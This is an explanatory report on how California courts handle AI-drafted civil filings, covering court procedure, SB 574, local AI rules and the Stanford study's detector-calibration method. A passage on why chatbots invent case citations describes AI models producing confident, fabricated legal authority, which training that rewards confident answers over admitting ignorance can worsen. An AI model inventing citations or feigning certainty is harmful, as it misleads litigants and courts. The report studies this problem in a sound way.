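# How California courts are responding to AI-drafted filings after the November 2026 Stanford study

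## How does a civil filing reach a California judge, and who sets the rules for it?

On November 19, 2026, Stanford University researchers reported that more than a third of the 2026 civil complaints they examined from Santa Clara and San Francisco counties showed signs of AI drafting, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The figure excludes debt collection cases. In Santa Clara, the share was near zero in 2022, according to the researchers' summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

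A complaint is the document that starts a civil lawsuit. In California, the plaintiff files it in a superior court, the trial court in each of the state's 58 counties. How the court can respond to a complaint written with a chatbot's help depends on who reads court papers and when, and on who has the power to make rules about them. California's rules on both predate the study.

### From complaint to ruling

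A hypothetical café owner in San Jose believes that a contractor botched her new kitchen, and she wants her money back. She has no lawyer, so a chatbot helps her write the complaint. The complaint sets out what happened in numbered paragraphs, then her claims (breach of contract and negligence), then the sum she wants. It might cite a statute or two, but it doesn't need to cite any court decisions, because a complaint mainly states facts and claims, and the legal argument comes later.

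Writing even this much used to be hard for people without lawyers. According to *Pro Se Automation*, a study of federal civil cases, anyone with an internet connection can now produce a passable legal document at almost no cost.

The first person at the court to handle the complaint is a clerk, who checks that the fee (or a request to waive it), the required forms and the signature are there. The clerk does not test whether the story is true or the claims sound, and has no power to turn a complaint away because it looks weak or reads like a chatbot's work. Under Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Civil Rules*, the café owner also hands in a blank notice, on which the clerk fills in the judge's name and the date of the first hearing. That judge, the "case management judge", will normally hear every motion before trial. But the first conference is about 180 days away, and until then the judge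 has little reason to open the file unless somebody asks for a ruling. (Debt collection suits, which the Stanford figure leaves out, run on a separate track without this automatic conference.)

So the other side is usually the first to read the complaint closely. The café owner has to serve the complaint on (formally deliver it to) the contractor, who then has 30 days to respond. The contractor's lawyer can file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations, or a demurrer, which argues that the law gives the café owner no claim even if every fact she alleges is true. For example, the lawyer might demur to the negligence claim on the ground that a broken contract is not negligence. California Courts' *Rule 3.1320. Demurrers* (2025) requires a separate paragraph for each ground, stating which claims it attacks.

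Case citations come in at the motion stage, when a party asks the judge for an order. Trellis' *Rule 3.1112. Motions-and other pleadings* (2024) requires a notice of hearing, the motion itself and a supporting memorandum. The memorandum, often called a brief, carries the legal argument, and a demurrer needs one too. *Rule 3.1113. Memorandum* requires it to discuss the statutes, cases and textbooks that support the party's position, and lets a judge treat a missing memorandum as an admission that the motion has no merit. The usual limits are 15 pages for the opening memorandum, 15 for the opposition and 10 for the reply, so one ordinary motion can give a judge 40 pages of legal argument, even if the complaint contained almost none. The Stanford researchers looked at complaints, while the fake cases that make the news turn up mostly in motions and briefs.

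California Courts' *Rule 3.1300. Time for filing and service of motion papers* (2026) refers to section 1005 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which ordinarily requires the moving side to file and serve its papers at least 16 court days before the hearing (court days exclude weekends and holidays). The opposition is due nine court days before the hearing and the reply five. If the contractor's lawyer files on the last permitted day, the café owner has only seven court days to read the memorandum, look up its cases and write the opposition.

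The opposing party, or their lawyer if they have one, has the strongest motive to look up the cases a filing cites. In a Los Angeles lawsuit involving the insurer State Farm, a former homeowner's lawyers found AI-generated cases in the company's filings, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). A person without legal training or a database subscription is much less likely to find such cases.

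The rules help her a little. Rule 3.1113 entitles her to ask for a copy of any federal or out-of-state case that the lawyer cites, and a judge may require one too. The rule does not extend this to California cases, except that a judge may require copies of very recent ones that are not yet in the official reports. The drafters presumably assumed that anyone in a California court could find a California case, an assumption that fails when the cited case does not exist.

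Once the papers are in, a research attorney on the court's staff may check the arguments against the law and draft a memo or proposed ruling for the judge, though not every judge has a research attorney for every motion. The judge then posts a tentative ruling, in Santa Clara generally by 2 p.m. on the court day before the hearing. A party contesting it must give notice by 4 p.m. that day. If nobody does, and the judge has not asked for oral argument, the tentative ruling automatically becomes the order. Since the reply may arrive only five court days before the hearing, the court can have as few as four court days with the complete papers.

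Ex parte applications, which seek an order on very short notice, move faster still. Under the Santa Clara rules, any written opposition is due by the end of the day the application is filed, and the court tries to rule within 24 to 48 hours, normally without a hearing. Fabricated citations seem most likely to go unnoticed in these applications.

In the café case, the judge might sustain the demurrer and let the owner rewrite her negligence claim, or overrule it and require the contractor to answer the complaint. The parties then exchange evidence and may file more motions. Santa Clara sends general civil cases to mediation or another form of dispute resolution before trial, unless the judge excuses them. If a case settles early, a judge may never read the complaint carefully.

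### Why AI invents citations

A language model, the software inside a chatbot, learns from a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It does not look anything up by itself.

Legal citations suit this kind of prediction unusually well because their form is so rigid. Rule 3.1113 requires the volume and page of the official reports and the year of decision. For example, the real citation *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) 16 Cal.4th 953 gives the parties' names, the year, and the location of the decision, which is page 953 of volume 16 in the fourth series of the California Supreme Court's reports. A model that has processed thousands of these citations has learned the pattern. For a famous case, the most likely string of words is also the correct citation, because the training text repeats it so often. For an obscure point, on which the model has seen few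 cases or none, the same process can still produce believable surnames, a volume and page, and a sentence about what the court decided. Nothing in the output distinguishes the invented citation from a real one. Training can make this worse when it rewards confident answers over admitting ignorance.

In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho criticized the assumption that ChatGPT or Claude is "a lookup engine for American English". Ho is faculty director of Stanford's RegLab, one of the two groups behind the complaint study. He was talking about a judge who had consulted chatbots, but a litigant who asks one for precedents makes much the same mistake.

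Many chatbots can now search the web or a legal database before they answer, which helps a good deal, but they can still skip the search, misquote a case they found, or cite a real case for something the court never decided. That last error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a quick search will show that the case exists, and the checker has to read the decision to find the mistake.

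Better tools may also make their users careless, because people are less likely to check a tool that is usually right. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris who tracks court cases worldwide involving AI errors, had counted more than 1,200 by April 2026, and the rate was still rising. "We have this issue because AI is just too good — but not perfect," he said in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

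### Who can make rules about AI in court papers

The Legislature has the widest power to set these rules, and it writes the Code of Civil Procedure. On August 31, 2026, it gave final approval to SB 574, a bill on how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI, by 75 votes to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

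The next authority below the Legislature is the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. The California Constitution requires it to adopt rules for court administration, practice and procedure, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). These rules, called the California Rules of Court, may not contradict a statute. Rule 10.430 specifically addresses generative AI. It required every court that does not ban its judges and staff outright from using the technology to adopt a policy on that use by December 15, 2025. Bray (2025) flagged this change for trial lawyers in *New 2026 Court Rules Revamp California Civil Litigation*. The rule applies to judges and court staff and imposes no duty on people who file papers.

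A superior court can adopt local rules, but its power over filings is limited. Under *Rule 3.20. Preemption of local rules*, the Judicial Council has reserved to itself the rules on pleadings (complaints and answers), demurrers, motions and the form of papers. A local rule in those fields is void unless a statute or a statewide rule permits it, with exceptions for matters such as trial proceedings. California Courts' *Rule 2.100. Form and format of papers* (2025) repeats the ban for format. So a county court that wanted to require an AI label on every complaint would probably need permission from the Legislature or the Judicial Council first. Rule 3.20 covers all local rules "relating to" pleadings and motions, so it could still apply even if the court argued that the label concerns the filer's conduct and not the pleading itself.

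Higher courts do strike down local rules that conflict with statewide ones. The legal site Law.co summarizes one such case, *Gharraee v. Trader Joe's*, decided in August 2026. Trader Joe's had submitted its notice of appeal electronically on the last day of the deadline, and the Stanislaus County court's filing system rejected it because a local rule barred electronic filing of such notices. The appeal court held that the local rule conflicted with a statewide rule.

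Local rules also change slowly. San Joaquin County's court updates its rules every January 1 and July 1, and its *Local Rules* page lists a public comment period of March 26 to May 11 for the July 2026 round. On that kind of schedule, a rule that a court began to draft after November 19, 2026 would miss January and take effect in July 2027. Most of Santa Clara's civil rules are also dated January or July. But there are exceptions, such as a notice about help for landlords and tenants that took effect on September 17, 2021, so a court can act faster when it needs to.

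An individual judge mostly seems unable to use standing orders, which are instructions that apply to everyone who appears before that judge, to do what the court as a whole cannot. *Rule 10.613. Local court rules-adopting, filing, distributing, and maintaining* defines "local rule" to include any order or policy of general application that a judge adopts for their own courtroom. If that definition also governs preemption, a judge's standing order on AI in motions is preempted just as a county rule would be. The judge has far more freedom within a single case. Courts have inherent power to control the litigation before them, as Advocate's *Improve your law and motion skills* explains, citing the *Rutherford* decision. For example, a judge who cannot find a case cited in the contractor's memorandum can order the lawyer to produce it.

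Lawyers also answer to the State Bar, which licenses and regulates them, and to the California Supreme Court, which approves their rules of professional conduct and has the final say on disbarment. A self-represented litigant (a person who conducts a case without a lawyer), such as the café owner, is subject only to the statutes, the court rules and the judge.

### What a signature on a court paper certifies

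One duty does bind both sides of the café case. Section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every complaint, motion or similar paper, from the lawyer or, where there is none, from the party. In the version in force before SB 574, which appears in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), anyone who presents such a paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances":

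- The paper does not mainly serve an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a nonfrivolous case for changing the law.
- The factual allegations have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation (the paper must identify any allegation of this second kind).
- The denials of the other side's facts have a basis in the evidence, or in a reasonable lack of information.

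"Presenting" a paper includes later advocating it, so a lawyer who relies on a colleague's memorandum at the hearing makes the same certification. A judge may impose sanctions for a breach.

The section applies in the same way to papers written by people and by chatbots. The third item matters most for the café owner's complaint. If the chatbot added an invented conversation with the contractor, she has certified that there is evidence for it.

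Fake citations fall mainly under the second item, though they don't quite fit it. Suppose the contractor's lawyer is right about negligence but cites a case that does not exist. Existing law still supports the argument, so a judge would have to stress the failure to make a reasonable inquiry or rely on something else, such as a lawyer's separate duty not to mislead the court.

SB 574 closes that gap for lawyers. From January 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), no paper filed in any court may contain a citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. The new sentence has no "best of the person's knowledge" qualifier. An earlier version of the bill said "personally read and verified", but legislators removed "read and", so a lawyer can perhaps comply without reading the whole decision. The sentence refers only to attorneys,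 so on the natural reading the café owner still makes the same four certifications.

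## What did the Stanford study find, and how far can its figures be trusted?

The Stanford researchers had no record of how the complaints were drafted, so they had to infer from the prose whether a chatbot had written them. A judge applying section 128.7 doesn't need to know that, only whether the person who signed the filing made a reasonable inquiry.

*Detection Objection*, a paper by researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its RegLab, covers complaints from four state courts. According to KQED, the researchers say it is the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases.

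### The figures

The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 19% of self-represented litigants' complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI drafting in 2024 and 72% did in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints in the county showed such signs in 2026. Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) gives the same 19% and 72%, but it covers the same study, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

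These shares imply that lawyers file most of the AI-drafted complaints in Santa Clara. If self-represented litigants filed 150 of every 1,000 complaints in the study, 108 of theirs (72%) would show signs of AI drafting, along with about 283 of the lawyers' 850, or 39% overall. The two groups would contribute equally only if the overall share were around 45%, which a reporter would probably not describe as "more than a third". A court that thinks of AI drafting as a problem of people without lawyers would therefore overlook most AI-drafted complaints.

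The evidence for San Francisco is weaker. Stanford HAI introduces "more than a third" as a Santa Clara figure, while KQED and Focal News apply it to both counties. It could be a separate result for each county or a pooled one, and a pooled figure would leave room for a large difference between the counties. For example, if the study had equal numbers of complaints from each county, rates of 42% and 28% would average 35%. It seems safest to treat the figure as a Santa Clara result that probably holds roughly in San Francisco too.

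Sampling error is a smaller worry. Even if the 72% came from only 100 complaints, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, far too little to explain a rise from 19%. With 1,000 complaints, it would be about three points.

The exclusion of debt collection matters more. These suits make up a large part of state courts' work, as the title of Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) suggests. Creditors and debt buyers tend to file them in bulk from templates, so including them would mostly have measured how many template complaints a few law firms had filed. But because the study excluded them, its one-third figure can't be applied to a county's total civil filings. If 400 of 1,000 civil complaints were debt cases with no signs of AI drafting, and a third of the other 600 showed such signs, that would be 200 complaints, or 20%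 of the total.

### Why one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98%

The researchers used AI detectors, programs that score how closely a text resembles machine-written prose. Stanford HAI reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Someone using that detector could therefore have concluded that AI use in the county's courts was rare or that it was nearly universal.

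Developers typically build a detector by collecting human writing from before ChatGPT, generating AI text, and training a model to tell the two apart. The model gives each new document a score, such as 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a document counts as AI-written.

One common way to choose a detector's threshold is to decide how many false accusations are tolerable. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, ran their detectors on about 80,000 web documents that they took to be human-written, and set each threshold so that only 1% of those documents scored above it. For one detector, the threshold was 86.3%, so a document it rated 80% likely to be AI-generated would count as human-written.

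The threshold matters little when a detector gives human and AI texts very different scores, as it often does on ordinary prose. In the same study, the commercial detector Pangram 4 caught 97.3% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.3% of fully human ones, averaged over a large set of tests.

AI drafting is harder to detect in legal writing. Stanford HAI points out that lawyers use a narrower vocabulary than most writers and repeat a lot of boilerplate, which gives detectors less evidence, and that the companies behind commercial detectors may not have trained them on legal documents. The researchers found that two detectors, Pangram and EditLens, either failed on court papers or needed extensive tuning. If boilerplate pushes most complaints toward similar scores, a small change in the threshold can change the result for hundreds of them. For example, if 800 of 1,000 complaints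 score between 0.4 and 0.6, with 100 above that range and 100 below, a threshold of 0.6 flags 100 complaints and a threshold of 0.4 flags 900.

The result can also depend on how researchers count AI-assisted texts. Pangram sorts texts into three groups (human, AI-assisted and AI), so anyone who reports a single percentage has to decide where the middle group goes. This matters a lot for court papers, because many people write a draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to tidy it up. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human-written essays after a language model had made only minor corrections, and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them without changing the content. If the café owner in San Jose had written her complaint herself and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar, a detector might well put it in the same group as one that a chatbot wrote from a single line of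 instructions.

Courts generally receive complaints as PDFs, some of them scans, and software must convert these to plain text before a detector can score them. This conversion can affect the score. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, found that Pangram 4 detected only 32.4% of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDFs. It also warns that software for reading scanned pages can insert symbols that AI models often use into text that a person wrote. Proofs are an extreme case because much of a formula is lost in plain text, but a badly scanned complaint could cause similar problems.

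### PhantomDocket and ScoreMix

To choose among settings that give such different answers, the researchers needed court papers whose origin they already knew. Human-written papers are easy to find because very few people drafted lawsuits with a language model before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. AI-drafted papers are harder to find because people rarely say that a chatbot wrote them. The researchers could have asked a chatbot to write some, but these might not resemble what litigants file after prompting, cutting, pasting and editing.

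The researchers solved this by using filings in which judges had found fabricated citations. A person may misremember a case's name, but hardly anyone invents several cases with quotations, so such a filing is strong evidence that somebody used AI. Damien Charlotin's database already listed these filings, and the researchers used nearly 1,000 of them, according to Focal News. They combined them with controls to make a benchmark, a fixed collection for testing detectors, called PhantomDocket.

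The controls matter as much as the fake citations, and they should resemble the AI examples in everything except the use of AI. If every AI example were a brief from a self-represented litigant and every human example a complaint from a large law firm, a detector could score well just by telling amateurs from professionals.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. It does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and he describes including them as a judgment call.

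The database grew from 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026 to 2,184 by October 10, or about five a day. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the October version and found that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of those and lawyers for 587. Among the lawyers' cases, the entry for the AI tool was "implied" in 321 and "unidentified" in 145. So in most of them the database doesn't identify the program the lawyer used, and often the judge inferred from the fake cases that the lawyer had used AI at all.

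With PhantomDocket in hand, the researchers could see what scores a detector gives to papers of known origin. Their second tool, ScoreMix, uses this to correct the scores of papers of unknown origin. Stanford HAI describes its output as the share of filings that resemble the ones with fabricated citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. The name suggests a mixture calculation, which usually works like this:

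1. Run the detector on the filings with fabricated citations and record how the scores are distributed.
2. Run it on filings from before ChatGPT and record those scores too.
3. Run it on the 2026 complaints.
4. Find the mix of AI-type and pre-ChatGPT scores that best reproduces the 2026 scores. The AI part of the mix is the estimate.

A calculation of this kind can estimate the total without deciding which individual complaints belong to the AI part.

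### A worked example

The simplest version of this correction uses a single threshold. In an invented example, a county receives 1,000 complaints, of which 350 are AI-drafted. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the other 650.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Not AI-drafted | 26 | 624 | 650 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

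A researcher sees only the bottom row. The detector flagged 30.6% of the complaints, which is too low, because it missed 70 AI-drafted complaints and wrongly flagged only 26 others. But if the researcher knows the detector's two error rates from a benchmark, the true share is easy to recover. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

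Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.306 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.266 / 0.76 = 0.35, the correct answer.

The correction also accounts for the detector's threshold. At a stricter threshold, the detector might catch only 50% of the AI-drafted complaints and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. It would then flag 188 of the 1,000 complaints, and the formula would give (0.188 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.35. At a very loose threshold, it might catch 98% and wrongly flag 60%. It would then flag 733 complaints, and the formula would give (0.733 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.35. The corrected estimate is the same in both cases, although the raw results are 19% and 73%, so a range of 10% to 98% does not by itself discredit the Stanford figures.

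But the error rates have to be right for the documents in question. If the detector in the first version flagged 10% of human-written complaints, the same 306 flags would mean that 29% of the complaints were AI-drafted. If it caught only 60% of the AI-drafted ones, the share would be 47.5%. The accuracy of the Stanford estimate therefore depends on how closely PhantomDocket matches the complaints people file in Santa Clara.

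### Where the calibration could go wrong

The estimate could be too high because a fabricated citation is evidence that AI supplied the citation, but not that AI wrote the text around it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, the lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. A lawyer can do that and still write every paragraph. If the benchmark contains many filings like this, some of its "AI" examples are really human prose, and the detector will appear to miss more AI text than it does. In the worked example, if a quarter of the benchmark's AI examples were human prose, the detection rate would look like 61% when it was really 80%, and the formula would turn a true share of 35% into 47%. This is the most serious objection to using fake citations as ground truth, though the researchers may have screened for such filings or designed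 ScoreMix to allow for them.

Another weakness has the opposite effect and leads the study to undercount AI-drafted complaints. People who file fabricated citations almost certainly did not check the chatbot's work, and they probably did not edit it much either. A careful lawyer who asks a chatbot for a first draft and then rewrites half of it will file something that looks much more human, and the study would group many such complaints with those written before ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of an earlier study that used detectors on court filings, cites research in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative, and this undercounting is a good reason to agree.

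The documents also differ in type, since most fake cases turn up in motions and briefs, while the study applies its method to complaints. A chatbot may not leave the same telltale signs when it describes a botched kitchen as when it explains the law of negligence. It is hard to guess whether this would raise or lower the result, and the answer depends a lot on the controls.

All of this affects the level more than the trend. In the worst case, all of the 19% of self-represented complaints flagged in 2024 were false alarms. If the false-alarm rate was the same in 2026, the formula would reduce that year's 72% only to about 65%, even if the detector missed no AI-drafted complaints. False alarms could explain the rise only if human-written complaints had become far more like AI text within two years. People do pick up phrases from chatbots, but probably not that quickly.

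The near-zero figure for 2022 is weaker evidence of ScoreMix's accuracy than it looks. Any sound method should find almost no AI drafting that year, because ChatGPT appeared only a month before the year ended. But ScoreMix compares filings with ones from before ChatGPT, so the method itself partly produces the near-zero result.

Later figures may be harder to interpret. KQED reports that the researchers expect detection to become more difficult "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style". If a repeat of the study in 2028 found a lower share, the most likely explanation might be that chatbots were writing more like lawyers. The benchmark can at least be updated for newer models for a while, because new examples keep appearing. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

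### Why a flag is weak evidence against one litigant

In the worked example, 26 of the 306 flagged complaints, about one in twelve, were not AI-drafted. These false alarms do not distort the estimate of the county's total, because the formula subtracts their expected number without identifying them. A judge therefore cannot use the formula to determine whether a particular complaint was AI-drafted.

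The reliability of a flag also depends on how common AI drafting is among the complaints tested. Suppose the same detector examined 1,000 complaints, of which only 10 were AI-drafted. It would correctly flag 8 of those 10. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the 990 human-written complaints, or about 40, so about five in six flags would be wrong. A judge who knew only the 4% figure would badly overestimate the chance that a flagged complaint was AI-drafted.

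False alarms are also unevenly distributed. Georgetown Law cites research by Stanford scientists who found that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and notes that this is relevant to people who go to court without a lawyer. Suppose that 50 of the 650 human-written complaints in the example came from non-native speakers, and that the detector wrongly flagged 30% of these but only 1.8% of the other 600. That makes 15 false alarms in the first group and about 11 in the second, for the same total of 26. The county estimate would still be 35% and the average false-alarm rate 4%, but a non-native speaker who wrote her own complaint would have a 30% chance of being wrongly flagged.

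She would also find it difficult to clear herself. A litigant accused of inventing a case can produce it, but she would have to prove that she had not used a chatbot, perhaps with old drafts if she kept any. Even if she had used one, that would not show that she had breached section 128.7.

Georgetown Law concludes that detectors offer "a limited signal, not a verdict". Researchers who use them on court papers tend to agree. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal complaints, sets its threshold using filings from before generative AI and describes its measure as a proxy that cannot prove AI use in any one case. Stanford's method has the same limit. A court could reasonably use the Santa Clara estimate to plan staffing or training, but it would be a mistake to run incoming complaints through the same software and question the people whose papers it flagged.

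### What the study did not measure

The Stanford figures leave out motions and briefs. Lawyers and litigants might use AI more for these filings because people without training find legal argument the hardest part, or they might use it less because a mistake there is more likely to bring a sanction. The figures also provide little information about defendants, who do not usually file complaints.

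The third is also not an estimate of how many complaints contain fabricated citations. The researchers used fake citations to calibrate their detectors, then looked for similar prose in complaints that may cite no cases at all. An AI-drafted complaint can be accurate throughout, and a lawyer who writes a brief by hand may still take a fake case from a chatbot.

Finding false citations is a separate task, and software is not yet very good at it. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 short excerpts from briefs and tested whether five AI models could find them. GPT-5, working in several steps with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same set of warnings, about six in ten of those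 warnings were false alarms. Part of the difficulty is that neither a person nor a program can look up every case without a subscription to a commercial legal database.

The missing rate cannot be calculated from the lists of known fabrications. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and Charlotin's database has more than twice as many cases, but both counts include only errors that somebody noticed. Vaquill writes that "nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were never challenged."

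The study also did not assess whether AI-drafted complaints were better or worse than others, or whether the people who filed them won. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who was not involved in the research, told reporters that using AI to draft a filing implies nothing about its quality. A rise from 19% to 72% would look the same whether AI was helping people who could never afford a lawyer write clearer complaints or producing confident complaints that fail at the first demurrer.

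## What have the Santa Clara and San Francisco courts done so far?

Neither court appears to have issued a rule, order or statement in response to the Stanford study, based on news searches from mid-November to early December 2026. The searches did not target the Judicial Council or Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, so either may have commented.

The Santa Clara and San Francisco courts had not responded to the study by December 5, but it had been out for only 16 days, so their silence doesn't mean much yet. Everything described below predates the study. Santa Clara already had a local rule on AI in court papers, while San Francisco seems to have none. A statewide rule covers the use of AI by judges and court staff.

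### Santa Clara's rule on AI in filings

Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Local Rules of Court* (2026) include a rule titled "Artificial Intelligence", which took effect on July 1, 2026. It is Rule 10 of the General Court and Administration Rules, on page 103 of 111, so a self-represented litigant who reads only the civil rules at the front will miss it.

The rule covers any person who submits a document, image or recording to the court, with or without a lawyer. It imposes three duties:

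- Anyone who files something certifies that it is accurate, whether or not AI helped to write it.
- Anyone who used generative AI must review the material for errors, gaps and "hallucinated output", and take reasonable steps to correct them.
- Anyone who files ex parte material containing text, recordings or images produced with AI must disclose this in the filing.

The certification is worded more strictly than the one in section 128.7, because it has no "best of the person's knowledge" qualifier. Suppose the café owner's chatbot gets the date of her contract wrong, and she misses the mistake despite checking the complaint carefully. She has probably complied with section 128.7, but under a literal reading of Rule 10 she has certified something false. A judge would probably not read it that way, since a local rule can't override a statute and Rule 10 itself requires only "reasonable steps"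 to correct AI errors. Rule 10 also sets no penalty, so a judge who wanted to impose one would have to rely on section 128.7 or on the general power to enforce local rules.

Rule 10 adds little to what a Santa Clara judge could already do about fabricated citations. It may be more useful as a warning, because it states that generative AI may produce fake information, which makes it harder for a litigant to argue later that nobody told her.

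The disclosure duty is new. The rule's examples of ex parte material include search warrant affidavits, declarations in support of wiretaps, requests for restraining orders and applications for provisional remedies (orders that protect a party's position until the case is decided). The judge often acts on these papers before the other side has read them. The opposing party is usually the one who finds fake cases, so it makes sense to require disclosure when no opposing party can check the papers.

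For example, if the café owner uses a chatbot to write part of her declaration for an emergency request to freeze the contractor's bank account, she has to disclose it. She would not have to disclose it if she put the same paragraphs in her complaint.

This duty is also broad, covering the output of any "Machine Learning or Artificial Intelligence tools". The rule defines AI as technology that lets computers reason, learn and act in ways that would typically require human intelligence, which seems to include translation apps and automatic transcription. A Spanish speaker who used her phone to translate a request for a restraining order would have to disclose it, as would a police officer who quoted a machine-made transcript of a body camera recording. Many people who file such documents won't realize that these tools count as AI. The rule doesn't prescribe any wording for the disclosure,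 so a single sentence is presumably enough.

It is doubtful whether the court can enforce the disclosure duty in ordinary civil cases. Rule 3.20, a statewide rule, reserves rules on pleadings, motions, ex parte applications and provisional remedies to the Judicial Council. It makes exceptions for local rules on criminal, family and harassment proceedings, so the duty looks fairly secure for search warrants and most restraining orders. No such exception covers the café owner's request to freeze a bank account. If a judge sanctioned her for failing to disclose that she used the chatbot, she could argue that this part of Rule 10 was void.

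Rule 10 doesn't require disclosure in complaints, so the court can't use it to count how many are AI-drafted. If the Stanford estimate is about right, the duty to review AI output has applied to roughly a third of new complaints outside debt collection since it took effect. The court has no routine way to know whether those filers complied.

### San Francisco's rules

San Francisco Superior Court also last revised its *Uniform Local Rules of Court* (2026) on July 1, 2026. None of the 21 rule titles refers to AI, and the rules on general matters, court administration and civil case management do not mention it. The court revised its administration rule in the same round and could have addressed AI there, since that rule covers matters as minor as bounced checks and the definition of a judge's vacation day.

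If the café owner sued in San Francisco instead, section 128.7 would still bind her, but she would apparently have no local duty to review a chatbot's work or to disclose it in an emergency application. San Francisco's Rule 1.1 allows sanctions against lawyers and self-represented litigants who break the local rules, but it does little to address AI-drafted filings if no local rule deals with AI.

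The court could copy the approach in its electronic filing rules, which make lawyers and parties solely responsible for removing personal identifiers and confidential information from their papers. The clerk does not check each paper for compliance, and the court may sanction violations. Santa Clara's Rule 10 similarly leaves filers to check for AI errors.

An individual judge may have gone further than the court. A web search found no standing order on AI from a San Francisco judge, but this is weak evidence because a judge may post such an order only on a department's own page. Santa Clara judges may also have their own orders. The March 2023 standing order at the front of that court's rulebook concerns lawyers' professionalism, not AI. Rule 3.20 would probably preempt a judge's general order on AI in motions anyway.

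San Mateo County, which lies between Santa Clara and San Francisco, has a policy for people who use AI in their filings, its Superior Court's *Court Policy on the Use of Generative AI*. San Francisco's lack of a rule therefore can't be explained simply by courts waiting for the state to act.

### When the local rules could change

San Francisco, like San Joaquin County, usually changes its rules in January or July. The public had 45 days to comment on each round of proposed changes for 2026. The comment period for the rules that took effect in January ran from September 17 to November 1, 2025 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Notice of Public Comment Period on Proposed Changes to Local Rules*, 2025), and the period for the July round ran from March 18 to May 2 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Notice of Public Comment Period on Proposed Changes to Local Rules*, 2026).

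If the January 2027 round followed the same calendar, comments closed 18 days before the Stanford study appeared. A web search found no notice for that round, so it is unclear whether San Francisco proposed anything on AI. Santa Clara may be preparing amendments too. A proposal that responds to the study would most likely appear around March 2027, for the July round.

### Rule 10.430: a policy or a ban

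The statewide rule on generative AI began with Chief Justice Guerrero. In her March 2024 State of the Judiciary address, she said that the courts had to deal with AI in "careful and deliberative fashion", according to Advocate Magazine's *The Judicial Council's task force on generative artificial intelligence*. She then assigned two judges to look into it, including Mary Greenwood, who led the appeals court that hears cases from Santa Clara County. A task force under another appeals court judge, Brad Hill, followed.

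Riquelmy reports in *Cal courts approve new rules for use of artificial intelligence* that many courts had wanted guidance. The Judicial Council adopted Rule 10.430 and its companion, Standard 10.80, on July 18, 2025, and both took effect that September. The rule required any court that did not prohibit its staff or judges from using generative AI to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025 (Judicial Council of California, 2025). It applies to the superior courts, the Courts of Appeal and the Supreme Court.

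A court that allowed AI could still restrict it, for example to a few approved programs. The task force drafted a model policy, but courts did not have to use it, according to a summary from the Judicial Council of California (2025). Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025) reports that the task force wanted to balance uniformity and flexibility because the technology was changing so quickly. A clerk in one county may therefore use a chatbot for work that would break the rules in the next county.

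Every policy has to contain certain things. BABL AI's *California Judicial Council Approves Guardrails for Generative AI Use in Court System* and Morgan Lewis between them list six:

- Staff and judges may not enter confidential or other nonpublic information into a public AI system.
- They may not use AI to discriminate unlawfully, or in ways that have a disparate impact on protected groups.
- They must check AI output for accuracy and correct hallucinations.
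- They must take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content.
- They must disclose the use of AI when the final version of a work for the public consists entirely of AI output.
- They must follow all applicable laws, court policies and ethical rules.

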